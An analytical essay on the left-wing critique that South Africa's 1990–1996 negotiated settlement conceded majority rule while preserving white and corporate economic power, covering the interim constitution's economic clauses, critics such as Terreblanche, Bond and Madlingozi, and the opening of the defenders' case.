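# The critique that South Africa's settlement traded political power for economic continuity

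## The settlement of 1990–1996 and its economic terms

Between 1990 and 1996 the leaders of South Africa's white-minority government and of the main liberation movement, Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC), negotiated an end to apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white rule that the National Party (NP) had enforced since it came to power in 1948. The resulting agreements, which South Africans call the negotiated settlement, include an interim constitution of 1993, under which every adult could vote for the first time in 1994, and a final constitution of 1996. The ANC won the 1994 election and formed the government. White South Africans lost control of the state, but most kept their farms, shares, houses and jobs.

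Critics on the left, including the economic historian Sampie Terreblanche, argue that the majority gained the vote in exchange for leaving the economy with its existing owners. Defenders reply that the settlement prevented a civil war and that nobody had better terms to offer. Much of the dispute depends on what the parties promised each other about the economy, and the written promises were fairly short.

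### Power and wealth in 1990

In 1990 Africans had no vote for the national parliament. Coloured (the official term for people of mixed descent) and Indian voters elected their own chambers, which the white chamber could outweigh. The 1996 census counted about 77 per cent of the population as African, 11 per cent as white, 9 per cent as coloured and just under 3 per cent as Indian. The white share in 1990 was probably a couple of percentage points higher.

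Incomes were also divided by race. Hirsch (2005), in *Season of hope*, a history of economic policy by an official in the ANC government, puts average white income per head at about 9.5 times the African figure. In 1989 about 52.7 per cent of Africans lived below the poverty line, against 1.6 per cent of whites. Wealth was even more unequal, because the law had long kept Africans from owning most land and commercial property. Real income per head fell by about 13 per cent between 1984 and 1993.

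*The Concentration of Economic Power in South Africa* (Trade Union Research Project, 1991) reports that six conglomerates controlled 86.3 per cent of the shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in January 1991. Anglo American, a mining group that had expanded into beer, paper, steel and banking, controlled just under 45 per cent by itself. Four of the six were controlled by families: Anglo American by the Oppenheimers, Rembrandt by the Ruperts, Liberty by the Gordons, and Anglovaal by the Hersovs and Menells. The other two, Sanlam and SA Mutual, were insurance companies. Each of the country's five main banking groups was controlled by one of the six.

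The 86.3 per cent measures control, which is looser than ownership. Sanlam's mining interests show how the gap arose. Gencor Beherende, a holding company, held 54 per cent of Gencor, which held 53 per cent of Samancor. Gencor Beherende could therefore control Samancor with an underlying stake of about 29 per cent. The research project worked for the trade unions and wanted a future government to curb the conglomerates, so its figures are worth checking. The business directory McGregor's Who Owns Whom gave a similar picture. The Mail & Guardian's *SA still secretive* (1995) reported the directory's estimate that Anglo American held 40.5 per cent of the market's value nearly a year after the election.

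The ANC had no such economic weight. It had the Freedom Charter, a 1955 manifesto that promised to nationalise banks, mines and monopolies. In *South Africa's Negotiated Settlement*, the historian Bundy (2023) observes that the movement had otherwise paid surprisingly little attention to economic policy before 1990.

### From the unbanning to the final constitution

The first contacts were secret. Callinicos (1996), a Marxist critic of the settlement, counts 47 meetings between the imprisoned Mandela and a government committee. Mandela began them on his own initiative and continued them despite initial objections from the ANC's leaders. In February 1990 the new president, F. W. de Klerk, lifted the ban on the ANC and its ally, the South African Communist Party (SACP), and released Mandela. That August the ANC suspended its armed struggle. According to both Callinicos and Bundy, the basic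 reason for the talks was that both sides had concluded that neither could defeat the other.

Formal negotiations opened in December 1991, when 19 parties met at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). White voters endorsed the process in a referendum in March 1992, but CODESA deadlocked in May and the ANC turned to mass protest. About 4 million workers joined a general strike in August. Political violence continued throughout the talks, and Bundy estimates that between 14,000 and 16,000 people were killed in 1990–1994. In September 1992 the government and the ANC signed a Record of Understanding that led them to resume negotiations.

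They still lacked a way to reassure the people who stood to lose most from majority rule. *Negotiations*, a 1992 article by SACP chairman Joe Slovo in the journal *African Communist*, opened a debate on how far the ANC could compromise. That debate led to the "sunset clauses", departures from majority rule that would expire or fade with time. The two main ones were a compulsory coalition government for a fixed period and job security for white civil servants.

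Slovo told The Independent that since neither side had won the struggle, neither would surrender at the negotiating table. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* also records a practical worry that the ANC had no civil service of its own ready to take over, and that the existing one, mostly Afrikaner, could sabotage a government that threatened it. Many in the ANC were appalled. Pallo Jordan, a senior figure in the movement, warned that the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre" by keeping the old officials, police and soldiers, as quoted in Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*. Bundy places the ANC's concession in the September Record of Understanding, while Callinicos places it afterwards. The later date seems more likely, since Slovo was still answering critics in a newspaper in late November.

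Talks among all the parties resumed in 1993. In April a white extremist assassinated Chris Hani, the SACP's general secretary, and the strikes and demonstrations that followed strengthened the ANC's demand for an early election date. In November the negotiators agreed on an interim constitution, which became law as the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993*. It took effect on 27 April 1994, during the election. The ANC won nearly two-thirds of the vote, the NP a fifth and the Zulu-based Inkatha Freedom Party a tenth, and all three entered a Government of National Unity with Mandela as president. In 1996 the new parliament, sitting as a Constitutional Assembly, adopted the final constitution. The same year the government announced Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR), a market-oriented economic strategy.

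### What the parties wrote into law

Six parts of the interim constitution protected wealth, public posts or a share in government. Each also left something for later governments to decide.

| Matter | Guarantee | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Private property (section 28) | The state could expropriate only under a law, for public purposes and with compensation | Courts could weigh other factors besides market value |
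| Land lost under racial laws (sections 121–123) | Dispossessed people and communities could claim restitution from the state | Parliament would set the conditions for claims |
| Central bank (sections 195–197) | The Reserve Bank would act independently to protect the value of the currency | An Act of Parliament would define its powers |
| Officials (sections 212 and 236) | Existing staff kept their employment, their pensionable pay and the real value of accrued pensions | New laws could change other conditions and merge departments |
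| State debt (section 239) | The new state took over the debts of the old one | Parliament could divide them between central and provincial government |
| Cabinet (sections 84 and 88) | Any party with 20 seats could claim ministries in proportion to its size | The president chose which ministries each party received |

The property clause did more for owners than anything else in the list. Bundy reports that big business sponsored it and the ANC at first resisted it. Its wording was less generous to owners than its critics sometimes imply. If the state and an owner could not agree on a price, a court had to set a "just and equitable" sum by considering five factors: the use of the property, the history of its acquisition, its market value, the owner's investments in it and the interests of those affected. A court could in principle award much less than market value to someone who had acquired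 land cheaply because the apartheid state had removed its occupants.

Restitution claims could go back no further than 19 June 1913, the date of the Natives Land Act, which barred Africans from buying land in most of the country. This excluded land that settlers had seized earlier in the wars of conquest. For eligible land in private hands, the state first had to certify that acquisition was feasible, and a court could then order the state to buy or expropriate the land and give it to the claimants. The owner received compensation under the same five-factor test. To the extent that courts stayed close to market prices, restitution would transfer land without taking much wealth from its owners, and taxpayers would pay the compensation.

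The constitution protected officials' pensions more firmly than their jobs. Nobody could cut the real value of a pension already earned, and nobody could change a public servant's retirement age without consent. But employment continued "subject to" other laws, and the constitution required the government to reorganise the whole administration. To guard against last-minute favours by the outgoing government, a commission under a judge could reverse improper appointments, promotions and contracts made between April 1993 and September 1994. The cabinet clauses were similarly limited. They entitled the NP to ministers and a deputy president, and urged the cabinet to seek consensus, but gave the party no veto.

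The elected assembly had to write a final constitution that complied with the Constitutional Principles, a schedule to the interim constitution that its preamble calls a "solemn pact". The principles required an independent Reserve Bank, a fair pension for every public servant and a power-sharing cabinet until 30 April 1999. No principle specifically protected property. The closest one required the final text to protect "universally accepted fundamental rights", after due consideration of the interim constitution's list of rights, which left room to argue about whether those rights included property.

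The property clause was the protection that mattered most to private owners, but it was among the least firmly entrenched, and the Constitutional Assembly had to decide on it again. The assembly kept the compensation rule in section 25 of the final constitution and added that the public interest includes land reform. The clause is hard to classify because democratically elected members adopted it, but the ANC held slightly less than the two-thirds of seats it needed to adopt a text alone.

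### What the elected government chose later

Neither constitution fixed tax levels, the size of the budget deficit, tariffs or the ownership of the mines. The ANC government decided these matters in office, most clearly through GEAR, which relied on tight budgets, private investment and exports to produce growth. Hirsch traces GEAR's timing and severity to the events of 1996: a falling rand, rumours about Mandela's health, nervousness over the first ANC finance minister, high interest rates and a public-sector wage settlement that had cost more than the government realised. He thinks the strategy might have looked rather different without one or two of these. Hirsch worked for that government and had some reason to present its choices as its own, but none of the causes he lists was a term of the 1990–1996 settlement. The government also decided, without the constitution requiring it, to cut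 tariffs, end various subsidies and adopt the policies known as black economic empowerment, which aimed to transfer company ownership and management to black South Africans.

Before the election, ANC leaders made some economic commitments that had no constitutional force. They held private talks with business, set aside the plan of their own Macro-Economic Research Group (MERG), and endorsed a letter to the International Monetary Fund promising spending restraint in return for a loan.

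The terms agreed in the settlement and the policies chosen by the government call for different explanations. If existing ownership and market policy survived because of the agreed terms, then the settlement itself constrained the majority. If they survived because of policies such as GEAR, a government with a large majority could lawfully have acted otherwise. A critic who still blames the settlement then has to show either that an unwritten bargain lay behind those policies or that pressures on the government left it little practical choice despite its legal freedom.

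### The idea of an elite pact

The critics' case borrows the concept of an elite pact, which the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter developed in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), a study of how dictatorships give way to elected governments, mainly in southern Europe and Latin America. They define a pact as an agreement among a select set of actors to redefine the rules for exercising power. It rests on "mutual guarantees for the 'vital interests' of those entering into it", a passage that the political scientist van Wyk (2009) applies to South Africa in *Cadres, Capitalists and Coalitions*. The parties need not make the agreement public, and they usually do not consult their followers. Each side gives up hope of total victory in return for a promise that the other will spare what it values most.

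O'Donnell and Schmitter also compared a transition to a chess game in which no player may take the king, which represents the property of the business class. They argued that every earlier transition to political democracy had observed this restriction. If they were right, economic continuity in South Africa was a normal part of a negotiated exit from authoritarian rule, and the ANC's leaders were no more timid than their counterparts in Spain or Brazil. That softens the charge of betrayal without contradicting the critique's account of what happened.

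South Africa fits the definition well in most respects. About two dozen parties attended the talks, but they worked by a rule of "sufficient consensus". Bundy explains that in practice this meant a proposal passed when the ANC and the NP agreed on it. South African History Online's account of CODESA quotes Slovo himself admitting that outsiders saw the negotiators as "a mysterious cabal". The definition fits less well on the role of followers, because strikes and demonstrations improved the ANC's terms at several points, white voters had a referendum, and an elected assembly wrote the final text.

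Van Wyk lists among the NP's gains an assurance that the ANC would not nationalise industry, but the interim constitution contains no such promise. It required the state to have a public purpose and to pay compensation, which would have made nationalisation expensive without forbidding it. If the NP or its business allies received a firmer assurance, it was given outside the constitutional text.

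## The critique: the vote conceded, the economy kept

The best-known version of the elite-pact critique came from Sampie Terreblanche (1933–2018), who had spent much of his career inside the Afrikaner establishment. He taught economics at Stellenbosch University, belonged to the National Party and to the Broederbond, a secret society of influential Afrikaners, and was deputy chairman of the state broadcaster. He became interested in poverty in 1973, when he joined a government commission on the living conditions of coloured South Africans. He left the National Party in 1987, and two years later he helped found the liberal Democratic Party and became its economic adviser.

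### From the secret talks to *Lost in Transformation*

In 1987 Terreblanche also began to meet the ANC's exiled leaders at hotels and country houses in England. Consolidated Goldfields, a British mining company, paid for the venues. In *Lost and found*, the economist Padayachee (2013) traces these talks to a telephone call that July from South Africa's intelligence service to Willie Esterhuyse, a Stellenbosch philosopher. Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, both future presidents, took part for the ANC. Politicsweb counts twelve meetings between November 1987 and May 1990.

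Terreblanche attended the first six meetings, but the organisers left him out of the last one, and Padayachee suspects they did so because of Terreblanche's outspoken views on economic policy. Terreblanche later heard that senior people at Sanlam, the Afrikaner insurance group, had also opposed his taking part in the negotiations of 1990–1994 because he favoured what he called social-democratic capitalism. So he knew several of the ANC's leaders personally, but he did not attend the economic meetings that became the centre of his critique.

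Terreblanche published the critique in two stages. *A History of Inequality in South Africa* (2002) described the transition as unfinished. According to the American legal philosopher Cornell (2013), it already argued that the parties had settled economic policy behind closed doors and kept it out of the constitutional talks. In *Lost in Transformation* (2012), Terreblanche called the transition complete but wrong, and he was harder on the ANC. Padayachee reads the later book as claiming that at least part of the leadership joined the compromise willingly. Terreblanche also wrote that "false prophets" had deceived the movement, and he never quite reconciled the two claims.

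Both books rest on a theory about what a vote can do. Terreblanche thought democratic capitalism joined a political system that treats citizens as equals to an economic system that depends on unequal property and opportunity. The combination works tolerably only if democracy is strong enough to restrain capitalism. Cornell reports Terreblanche's conclusion that this had never been the case in South Africa. The Dutch East India Company had itself been the government until 1795, British officials had then served imperial business, and from 1910 the mining companies had dominated one white government after another. On this view, the ANC inherited a state that had always been weaker than business, and universal suffrage did not by itself change that.

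### The bargain as Terreblanche told it

Terreblanche called the stronger partner the minerals-energy complex, a term he took from the economists Ben Fine and Zavareh Rustomjee. It means the mining, energy and finance companies whose links with each other and with the state shaped how the rest of the economy developed. Padayachee, who is sympathetic, complains that Terreblanche asserts the complex's power more than he demonstrates it.

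Africa Is Country's *The New South Africa's original 'State Capture'*, an extract from the 2012 book, outlines the meetings. From 1990, Mandela regularly met Harry Oppenheimer, whose family controlled Anglo American, for lunch or dinner. Other mining and energy companies then began meeting a core of ANC leaders at Little Brenthurst, Oppenheimer's estate. As more executives joined, the group began meeting at night at the Development Bank of Southern Africa, a state bank between Johannesburg and Pretoria. In a 2013 interview published by IOL, Terreblanche said participants could park behind the building, where motorway drivers would not notice them. According to Padayachee's summary of the book, American and British diplomats, the NP, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also took part.

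Terreblanche's main evidence that these meetings mattered is a change in the ANC's published policy. From February 1990 until early 1992, its economic documents called for "growth through redistribution", in which the state would first raise the incomes and services of the poor, whose spending would then create demand for local industry. *Ready to Govern*, the policy document of May 1992, left the phrase out. Terreblanche says that the ANC never again stressed the need for comprehensive redistribution, and that its later policy put growth first and expected the benefits to trickle down. In his account, the talks reached their climax in late 1993, when the Transitional Executive Council, a multiparty body that oversaw the run-up to the election, sought an IMF loan of $850 million. He told his interviewer that the statement of economic policy that came with the loan was GEAR in embryo.

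He offered three explanations for the ANC's change of mind. Business and Western officials may have convinced its leaders by argument, at a time when the Soviet collapse had left the American economic model looking like the only one that worked. The Americans may have hinted that they could destabilise the economy. Or money may have changed hands, although Terreblanche admitted that nobody could prove this and that he was speculating. What he did assert was a longer-term reward. Companies would create lucrative openings for an emerging ANC elite, who could then live as the white elite lived. Once the parties had provided for the old rich and the new rich and accepted the lenders' conditions, they regarded large-scale redistribution as unaffordable. (Whether the meetings produced a firm agreement at all is disputed, and Padayachee regrets that Terreblanche stops short of the evidence at exactly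 this point.)

The most specific restraint Terreblanche described was a ceiling on taxes of about 25 or 26 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). If the government went higher, he said, the credit-rating agencies would downgrade the country. This was supposed to explain how an elected government with full legal power over taxation could still be constrained. But lenders and rating agencies can impose that penalty whether or not anyone has made a secret promise. If the ceiling was real, it is weaker evidence for a pact than Terreblanche thought.

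### A tax of half a per cent

His remedy predated the claim about the night meetings and was much milder than the language of betrayal might suggest. On 11 November 1997 he testified under oath to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating the abuses of the apartheid years. The transcript in the commission's *Business Hearings* (1997) records his proposal for an annual tax of 0.5 per cent, for 10 or 20 years, on everyone with net assets above R2 million. The proceeds would go to roughly the poorest 40 per cent of the population.

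Terreblanche based his case for the tax on how the fortunes had been made. He said white politicians and white business had built a system between about 1890 and 1924 that pushed Africans off the land and into low-paid work, and had then kept it going for decades. Migrant mineworkers earned less in real terms in 1972 than in 1911, while white miners' real wages roughly doubled. In 1970 the state spent about twenty times as much per head on educating whites as on educating Africans. He concluded that white wealth and African poverty were both undeserved, and he included his own father among the farmers who had profited from cheap labour. Following the political theorist Mahmood Mamdani, he distinguished the few perpetrators from the many beneficiaries, so a white South African who had never harmed anyone could still owe something.

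Alex Boraine, the commission's deputy chairman, wondered whether a single payment might work better, and mentioned that critics had called such a tax unconstitutional because it would fall on one race. Terreblanche responded to the question about a single payment by citing West Germany's postwar levy, which had let people who kept their property through the war pay either a lump sum or small instalments over decades. He answered the objection about race by saying that the tax should fall on anyone above the threshold, including black leaders who had grown rich by working within apartheid's institutions.

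The proposal would have left ownership almost untouched. Even if the tax applied to the whole of a fortune that never grew, it would take 5 per cent over 10 years and 10 per cent over 20. A fortune earning a normal return would keep growing. The tax would not have raised very much revenue either. If everyone above the threshold together owned wealth equal to a year's GDP, it would have raised half a per cent of GDP a year. In the 2013 interview Terreblanche wanted the state to collect another 4 or 5 per cent of GDP for things like water, sewerage and roads in the shack settlements, and the wealth tax could have covered only a small part of that. He told the commission that the tax's value would be partly symbolic, and he wanted a second body, a justice and reconciliation commission, to explain to beneficiaries how the system had enriched them.

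Business still rejected the tax, as the Mail & Guardian's *Business rejects wealth tax* (1997) reported the next day. James Selfe of the Democratic Party, which Terreblanche had helped to found, called the idea absurd and close to a punishment for being wealthy, according to SAPA's *Apartheid Wealth Tax Proposal Absurd* (1997). The Truth and Reconciliation Commission wrote in its report that if a wealth tax was not the way forward, the country urgently needed some other measure. By March 2003 it had gone further, recommending a once-off wealth tax on business and industry, as the Mail & Guardian's *TRC wants wealth tax for apartheid victims* (2003) reported. Companies had by then put about R800 million into a voluntary trust, a sum the commission called paltry.

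Terreblanche returned to the tax in *South Africa's original 'state capture'*, an article published in the year of his death. He blamed "neoliberal elites" within the ANC government for turning it down and called on the country to revisit the decision. The episode is awkward for defenders of the settlement, because a tax this small would not have frightened many investors by its direct cost and the property clause did not obviously forbid it. It is slightly awkward for Terreblanche too, because an elected government was free to adopt the tax and chose not to.

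### The argument in five premises

Other critics tell the story differently, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Large companies and their allies sought guarantees about ownership and economic policy before they would accept majority rule.
2. A core of ANC leaders gave those guarantees, mostly out of sight of their followers, and some of them later grew rich.
3. The guarantees ruled out redistribution on the scale that apartheid's damage required.
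4. As a result, mass poverty and extreme inequality continued under majority rule.
5. The ANC could have taken another course without giving up democracy or starting a war.

The critics conclude that the settlement conceded the vote but preserved white and corporate economic dominance, and they blame the people who made the settlement.

The first two claims are about what people did in private. Both could be true without much following from them, since politicians routinely reassure business. The argument's strength depends on the claim that the guarantees were binding in practice. The persistence of poverty cannot establish this, since poverty might have persisted for other reasons, such as bad schools or a falling gold price. The claim that another course was available makes the argument an accusation as well as an explanation.

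The more a critic attributes the ANC's concessions to outside pressure, the harder it is to argue that the ANC could have refused. If Washington was able and willing to wreck the economy, as Terreblanche suggested, defying it might have left the poor worse off. The best answer comes from critics who think the ANC could have drawn on its millions of organised supporters but chose not to.

### What business wanted and what it offered

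Moeletsi Mbeki, a political economist and brother of Thabo Mbeki who also published *Lost in Transformation*, has the most detailed theory of how business got its guarantees. He told Nieuwoudt in an interview, *South Africa's Black Economic Empowerment Has Failed* (2009), that white "oligarchs" had invented black economic empowerment to buy off the leaders of the resistance. In his account, they gave these leaders what looked like huge assets at no cost, and in return got influence over economic policy and early access to government contracts. *Architects of Poverty* (2021), the South African Labour Bulletin's review of his book, quotes the aim as he saw it, which was "to wean the ANC from radical economic ambitions", above all nationalisation.

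His evidence is partly circumstantial. At a webinar reported in Daily Maverick's *Moeletsi Mbeki*, he pointed out that Sanlam, not the ANC, had set up the first empowerment company, New African Investments Limited. He added that the early beneficiaries were all Africans, whereas the ANC had been an alliance across racial lines since the 1950s and would never have designed a scheme that left out its Indian and coloured members. But a company choosing partners for their political connections, with no plan to capture economic policy, would also explain this pattern.

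Mbeki also thinks the leaders were so easy to buy because they had no property of their own. Before 27 April 1994, he told the Mail & Guardian, political power belonged to the owners of mines, banks and supermarkets. Afterwards it belonged to people who owned none of these and therefore had to live off the state. Terreblanche thinks the vote failed to shift power away from the owners, whereas Mbeki thinks power did shift, and that the new rulers' lack of property led to the trouble that followed. Their remedies also differ sharply. Mbeki would abolish black economic empowerment in a day and put public money behind entrepreneurs, and he says anyone who wants reparations should ask the Dutch and the British.

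### Why ANC leaders agreed

Ronnie Kasrils has given the frankest account of the decision, since he counts himself among those responsible. He sat on the ANC's national executive for 20 years, belonged to the Communist Party's leadership, and was minister for intelligence from 2004 to 2008. In a June 2013 Guardian article, *How the ANC's Faustian pact sold out South Africa's poorest*, he argued that the ANC had tied the country to market fundamentalism and that its leaders had lost faith in their mass following's ability to overcome the obstacles ahead. The article drew several replies. In one of them, *Was South Africa sold out in 1994?*, Petersen argues that Kasrils is mistaken.

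Kasrils explained himself at more length that December, in Democracy Now!'s *From Marxism to Neoliberalism* (2013). On the day of his release in 1990, Mandela had publicly committed himself to the Freedom Charter and to control of the mines, banks and monopolies. In 1992 he attended the World Economic Forum at Davos and came home saying that growth depended on the private sector and that nationalisation would drive away the foreign investment the country needed. Slovo, Kasrils and the rest of the ANC's left, then the dominant group, went along with him, and Kasrils recalls "no real debate or argument".

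The leaders postponed the economic questions because political power was finally within reach and they were afraid of losing it. Undercover police and soldiers were working with right-wing extremists, and a civil war seemed possible. The leaders meant to return to the economic questions, but by the time it was safe to do so, Kasrils says, a new class of black businesspeople had become junior partners of the large corporations, and nationalisation had become unthinkable.

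This version of the critique does not depend on the Development Bank, because Mandela announced his change of mind in public and the pact Kasrils describes consists mostly of the left's silence. It also accepts the main point made by the settlement's defenders, that there was a danger of war. Kasrils adds an explanation of how a reasonable postponement could become permanent. The delay gave some people in the movement time to acquire an interest in never reopening the question.

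Ideology may have made the delay easier to accept. In *Something rotten in the ANC state*, Wainwright points to the Communist Party's doctrine of socialism in two stages, which in its usual reading meant building up capitalism first. Someone who believed this could in good conscience leave the mines with Anglo American in 1994. If the doctrine mattered as much as Wainwright thinks, some of those who conceded the economy were following their own theory and needed no bribe or threat.

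### Poverty and the claim that there was another way

Terreblanche described the result in terms of income, saying in 2013 that the richest 20 per cent of South Africans received about 75 per cent of the total and the poorest half less than 8 per cent. He credited the government for social grants, without which he thought the poverty of some 14 million people would have been unbearable, but called them the only positive change for the poorer half.

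Julius Malema turned the same grievance into a political programme. He campaigned to nationalise the mines as leader of the ANC's Youth League, and founded the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) after the party drove him out. His followers say they left because the ANC had strayed from the Freedom Charter. Malema's contribution to the critique is the claim that the Charter already set out an alternative. *Undermining liberation*, Bond's review of Terreblanche's 2012 book, adds a detail about how the nationalisation campaign ended. The head of the Chamber of Mines acknowledged that the chamber had helped to finance the ANC's own research on nationalisation and had privately lobbied important people in the debate. This shows that mining companies were still working to keep their guarantees long after the settlement, which they presumably would not have done if a pact had put the matter beyond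 doubt.

Patrick Bond, a political economist who worked on policy documents for the first ANC government, has made the most sustained case that another course was open. In *Elite Transition*, Bond (2000) observes that Zambia's nationalist leaders took about 25 years to move from economic self-reliance to market orthodoxy, Zimbabwe's about 10, and the ANC less than five. He wanted to get past talk of a sell-out and establish which policies had been feasible. His main candidate is the Reconstruction and Development Programme, the ANC's platform in the 1994 election, which he considered realistic given the global balance of forces at the time. Another is the MERG report, which proposed that public investment should lead growth and reduce poverty. According to Padayachee, the report was shelved at a Johannesburg hotel on 3 December 1993, a few days before the transitional council approved the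 IMF loan. He adds that MERG officials had suggested softening the letter to the IMF, but that it was sent unchanged.

These documents show that ANC economists had drawn up alternatives, but not that the alternatives would have worked or that the government could have carried them out against the resistance of investors. *Starting from Scratch?* (Saul 2002) partly fills this gap. In it John Saul, a Canadian political scientist and long-standing supporter of the liberation movements, charged the ANC with choosing the wrong economic policies and with demobilising its supporters except at election time. The two errors are connected, because a government facing hostile investors has more room to act if unions, civic associations and churches are ready to strike, march and put up with some hardship on its behalf. By demobilising them, the ANC gave up its main counterweight to capital. Saul was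 replying to Jeremy Cronin, a leading figure in the Communist Party, who objected to his tone but agreed with him on both counts. Cronin's agreement, eight years after the election, is better evidence than most of what the critics offer, because he was a senior member of the ANC's own alliance.

### Bond's twelve deals

In a later article for The Conversation, Bond listed twelve economic decisions, which he called the "devils" with whom Mandela had made his pact. The table lists them with any harm Bond attributes to each, and adds who took each decision.

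| | Deal | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaying $25 billion of apartheid-era foreign debt, money that could have met basic needs | Interim constitution, which transferred the debt |
| 2 | Formal independence for the Reserve Bank, which freed it from democratic control and led to high interest rates | Interim constitution |
| 3 | The $850 million IMF loan, with conditions that included spending cuts, lower wages and an end to import surcharges | Transitional Executive Council, 1993 |
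| 4 | Keeping the old government's finance minister, Derek Keys, and Reserve Bank governor, Chris Stals | Elected government |
| 5 | Joining the World Trade Organization as a "transitional" and not a developing economy, which ruined many clothing, textile and appliance firms | Negotiated before the election, in force from 1995 |
| 6 | Cutting the main tax on companies from 48 to 29 per cent | Elected government |
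| 7 | Privatising parts of the state, such as the telephone company Telkom | Elected government |
| 8 | Relaxing exchange controls, which let the rich move money abroad and pushed up interest rates | Elected government |
| 9 | Adopting GEAR, which missed its own targets and brought austerity | Elected government |
| 10 | Strong constitutional property rights, which limited redress | Interim and final constitutions |
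| 11 | Letting the insurers Old Mutual and Sanlam stop being mutual societies, which gave wealth built up over generations to current shareholders | Elected government |
| 12 | Letting most of the ten largest companies move their headquarters and main share listings abroad | Elected government |

Only three of the twelve items on the list were terms of the interim constitution, and seven were decisions of the elected government. The list is therefore better evidence that ANC leaders made bad choices than that the settlement constrained them. Bond would probably not object, since he answers "both" when asked whether Mandela was pushed or jumped. He thinks the leaders mainly wanted to comply with world economic orthodoxy after their Soviet sponsors had gone.

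The deals do interact, however, in a way that supports the critics' case. A government with tight exchange controls can tax wealth fairly heavily because the owners cannot easily move it abroad. The same tax is riskier after the government has relaxed the controls and let the biggest companies move their listings to London or New York. The early decisions on Bond's list could therefore have created a constraint that was absent or much weaker in 1994. On this reading, no secret promise was needed, because the guarantees became binding gradually through measures that were each lawful and reversible when the government adopted them.

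Bond praises Terreblanche's call for a wealth tax and for reparations from foreign companies, but complains that Terreblanche "refuses to tackle the ownership of the means of production". Bond is a Marxist and thinks that taxing the mine owners, though welcome, would leave them in charge.

### The constitution as the last stage of conquest

Other critics argue that even nationalisation would not address the original wrong. The philosopher Mogobe Ramose and the legal scholars Joel Modiri and Tshepo Madlingozi hold that this wrong was the conquest of African societies by European settlers, and that the 1996 constitution preserves its results. They draw on the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), which broke away from the ANC in 1959, and on the Black Consciousness movement of the 1970s.

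In *The Proposed Amendment to the South African Constitution* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2018), Madlingozi argues that settlers took the land in a series of wars, subdued the last independent African kingdom in 1879, and founded a state for themselves in 1910. The constitutions of 1961, 1983, 1993 and 1996 each amended that state and admitted more people to it without dissolving it, and the change of government in 1994 left it in place. Madlingozi calls this pattern "evolutionary" constitution-making and regards it as a way for settlers to keep their position by winning the consent of those they had conquered.

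Modiri, in *Narrating Constitutional Dis/Order in Post-1994 South Africa*, explains why the ANC accepted the settlement. The ANC saw the struggle as a conflict within one society that had shut out some of its members, so it could accept legal continuity with the old order as long as everyone was included. The PAC and Black Consciousness saw a conflict between two societies, one of which had usurped the other's country. On this second view, inclusion cannot settle the dispute, because the conquered people lost sovereignty, the power to make final decisions about their land and law, and an African president who governs under rules derived from the conquest has not recovered it. In an article criticising the claims of Jan Smuts, a white prime minister, Ramose accordingly writes of constitutionalism in "conqueror South Africa" up to and including the 1996 Constitution.

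The property clause is the clearest example. A contributor to The Journalist reports the charge that the constitution in effect enshrines a European "right of conquest", because it leaves the results of 350 years of dispossession in place. Duncan (2011), who is not one of this group, calls it a cruel twist of fate that, in practice, a black government took on the duty of paying for property that whites had taken from black people. The 1913 cut-off for restitution claims gives the charge some support, because it excludes the land taken in the wars of conquest.

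Madlingozi applies the same standard to Malema. In February 2018 the National Assembly adopted a motion, first proposed by the EFF, to begin amending the property clause so that the state could expropriate land without compensation. The amendment failed in 2021 because it did not get a two-thirds majority. Madlingozi thought such a change might be indispensable for land reform and still fall short of decolonisation. The EFF takes its programme from the Freedom Charter, which opens by declaring that South Africa belongs to all who live in it, black and white, and he reads that as giving up the claim to recover the land. The party also promises to carry out its revolution within the constitution, which he thinks is impossible.

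He wants a new, "post-conquest" constitution, written through an all-inclusive process, that would restore the standing of African kingdoms and legal traditions and put reparation, redress and restitution at its centre. The present constitution offers access to housing, health care and other goods within the state's available resources. His closest model is Bolivia's 2009 constitution, which grants autonomy to indigenous legal orders. In a separate chapter, Madlingozi derives the idea from African nationalists before 1994 and from Ramose.

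Terreblanche's social democracy is very different from this. He wanted a stronger elected government to tax and spend more within the existing state, and he was prepared to tax rich black collaborators along with rich whites. His tax would also have treated fortunes above R2 million as their holders' lawful property, with a debt attached. For the conquest critics, the title itself is invalid, at least to land, and paying half a per cent a year on it would not make it valid. The two critiques also depend on different evidence. Terreblanche's would be much weaker if historians showed that the night meetings had settled nothing, but that finding would not affect the conquest critique, which rests on the published text of the constitution and a judgement about what justice requires after a conquest.

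That judgement leaves many questions unanswered. Madlingozi warns against dividing the land again along "tribal" lines, but he does not say who would own a particular farm or mine under the new constitution, or what would happen to the millions of people, black and white, whose houses stand on conquered land. Modiri thinks it is premature to demand such answers. The scholars who hold this view, he points out, are few and have only recently found a place in the universities, while the constitution's defenders have had thirty years and ample funding to work out their answers.

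## The defence: peace first, under tight constraints

Defenders of the settlement usually ask what the ANC could have obtained in 1990–1994 before asking what justice required. They have several arguments, which people on both sides tend to treat as one. For example, the ANC had not defeated the army, which was a good reason to bargain with the generals but not obviously a reason to let Anglo American keep the mines.

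### An undefeated state

According to a legend that circulates online, the man who walked out of prison in February 1990 was a lookalike named Gibson Makanda, whom the authorities had substituted for Nelson Mandela to negotiate a sell-out. In *Debunking the 'Mandela Sold Out' Myth*, the politician and former newspaper editor Songezo Zibi (2026) treats this as an extreme version of the common charge that Mandela sold out. He answers that too many people wrongly believe the liberation movement had defeated the apartheid government. The government had severe problems, but the movement had not won the war, so it had to make concessions to get the government's consent.

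Jeremy Cronin of the Communist Party described the balance of forces more fully in a 2002 reply to Saul in the socialist magazine Monthly Review. From 1976 onwards black South Africans had boycotted shops, schools, buses and rents, and workers had stayed at home. These protests made apartheid unworkable and increasingly unprofitable. But the protesters only withdrew their labour and custom from the centres of power, and never came close to taking those centres over. The police and army remained well organised and far stronger than anything the ANC could field. South African attacks and lenders' austerity programmes were wearing down the neighbouring states that had helped the ANC. The Communist Party called the situation a "reciprocal siege", a phrase it took from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci.

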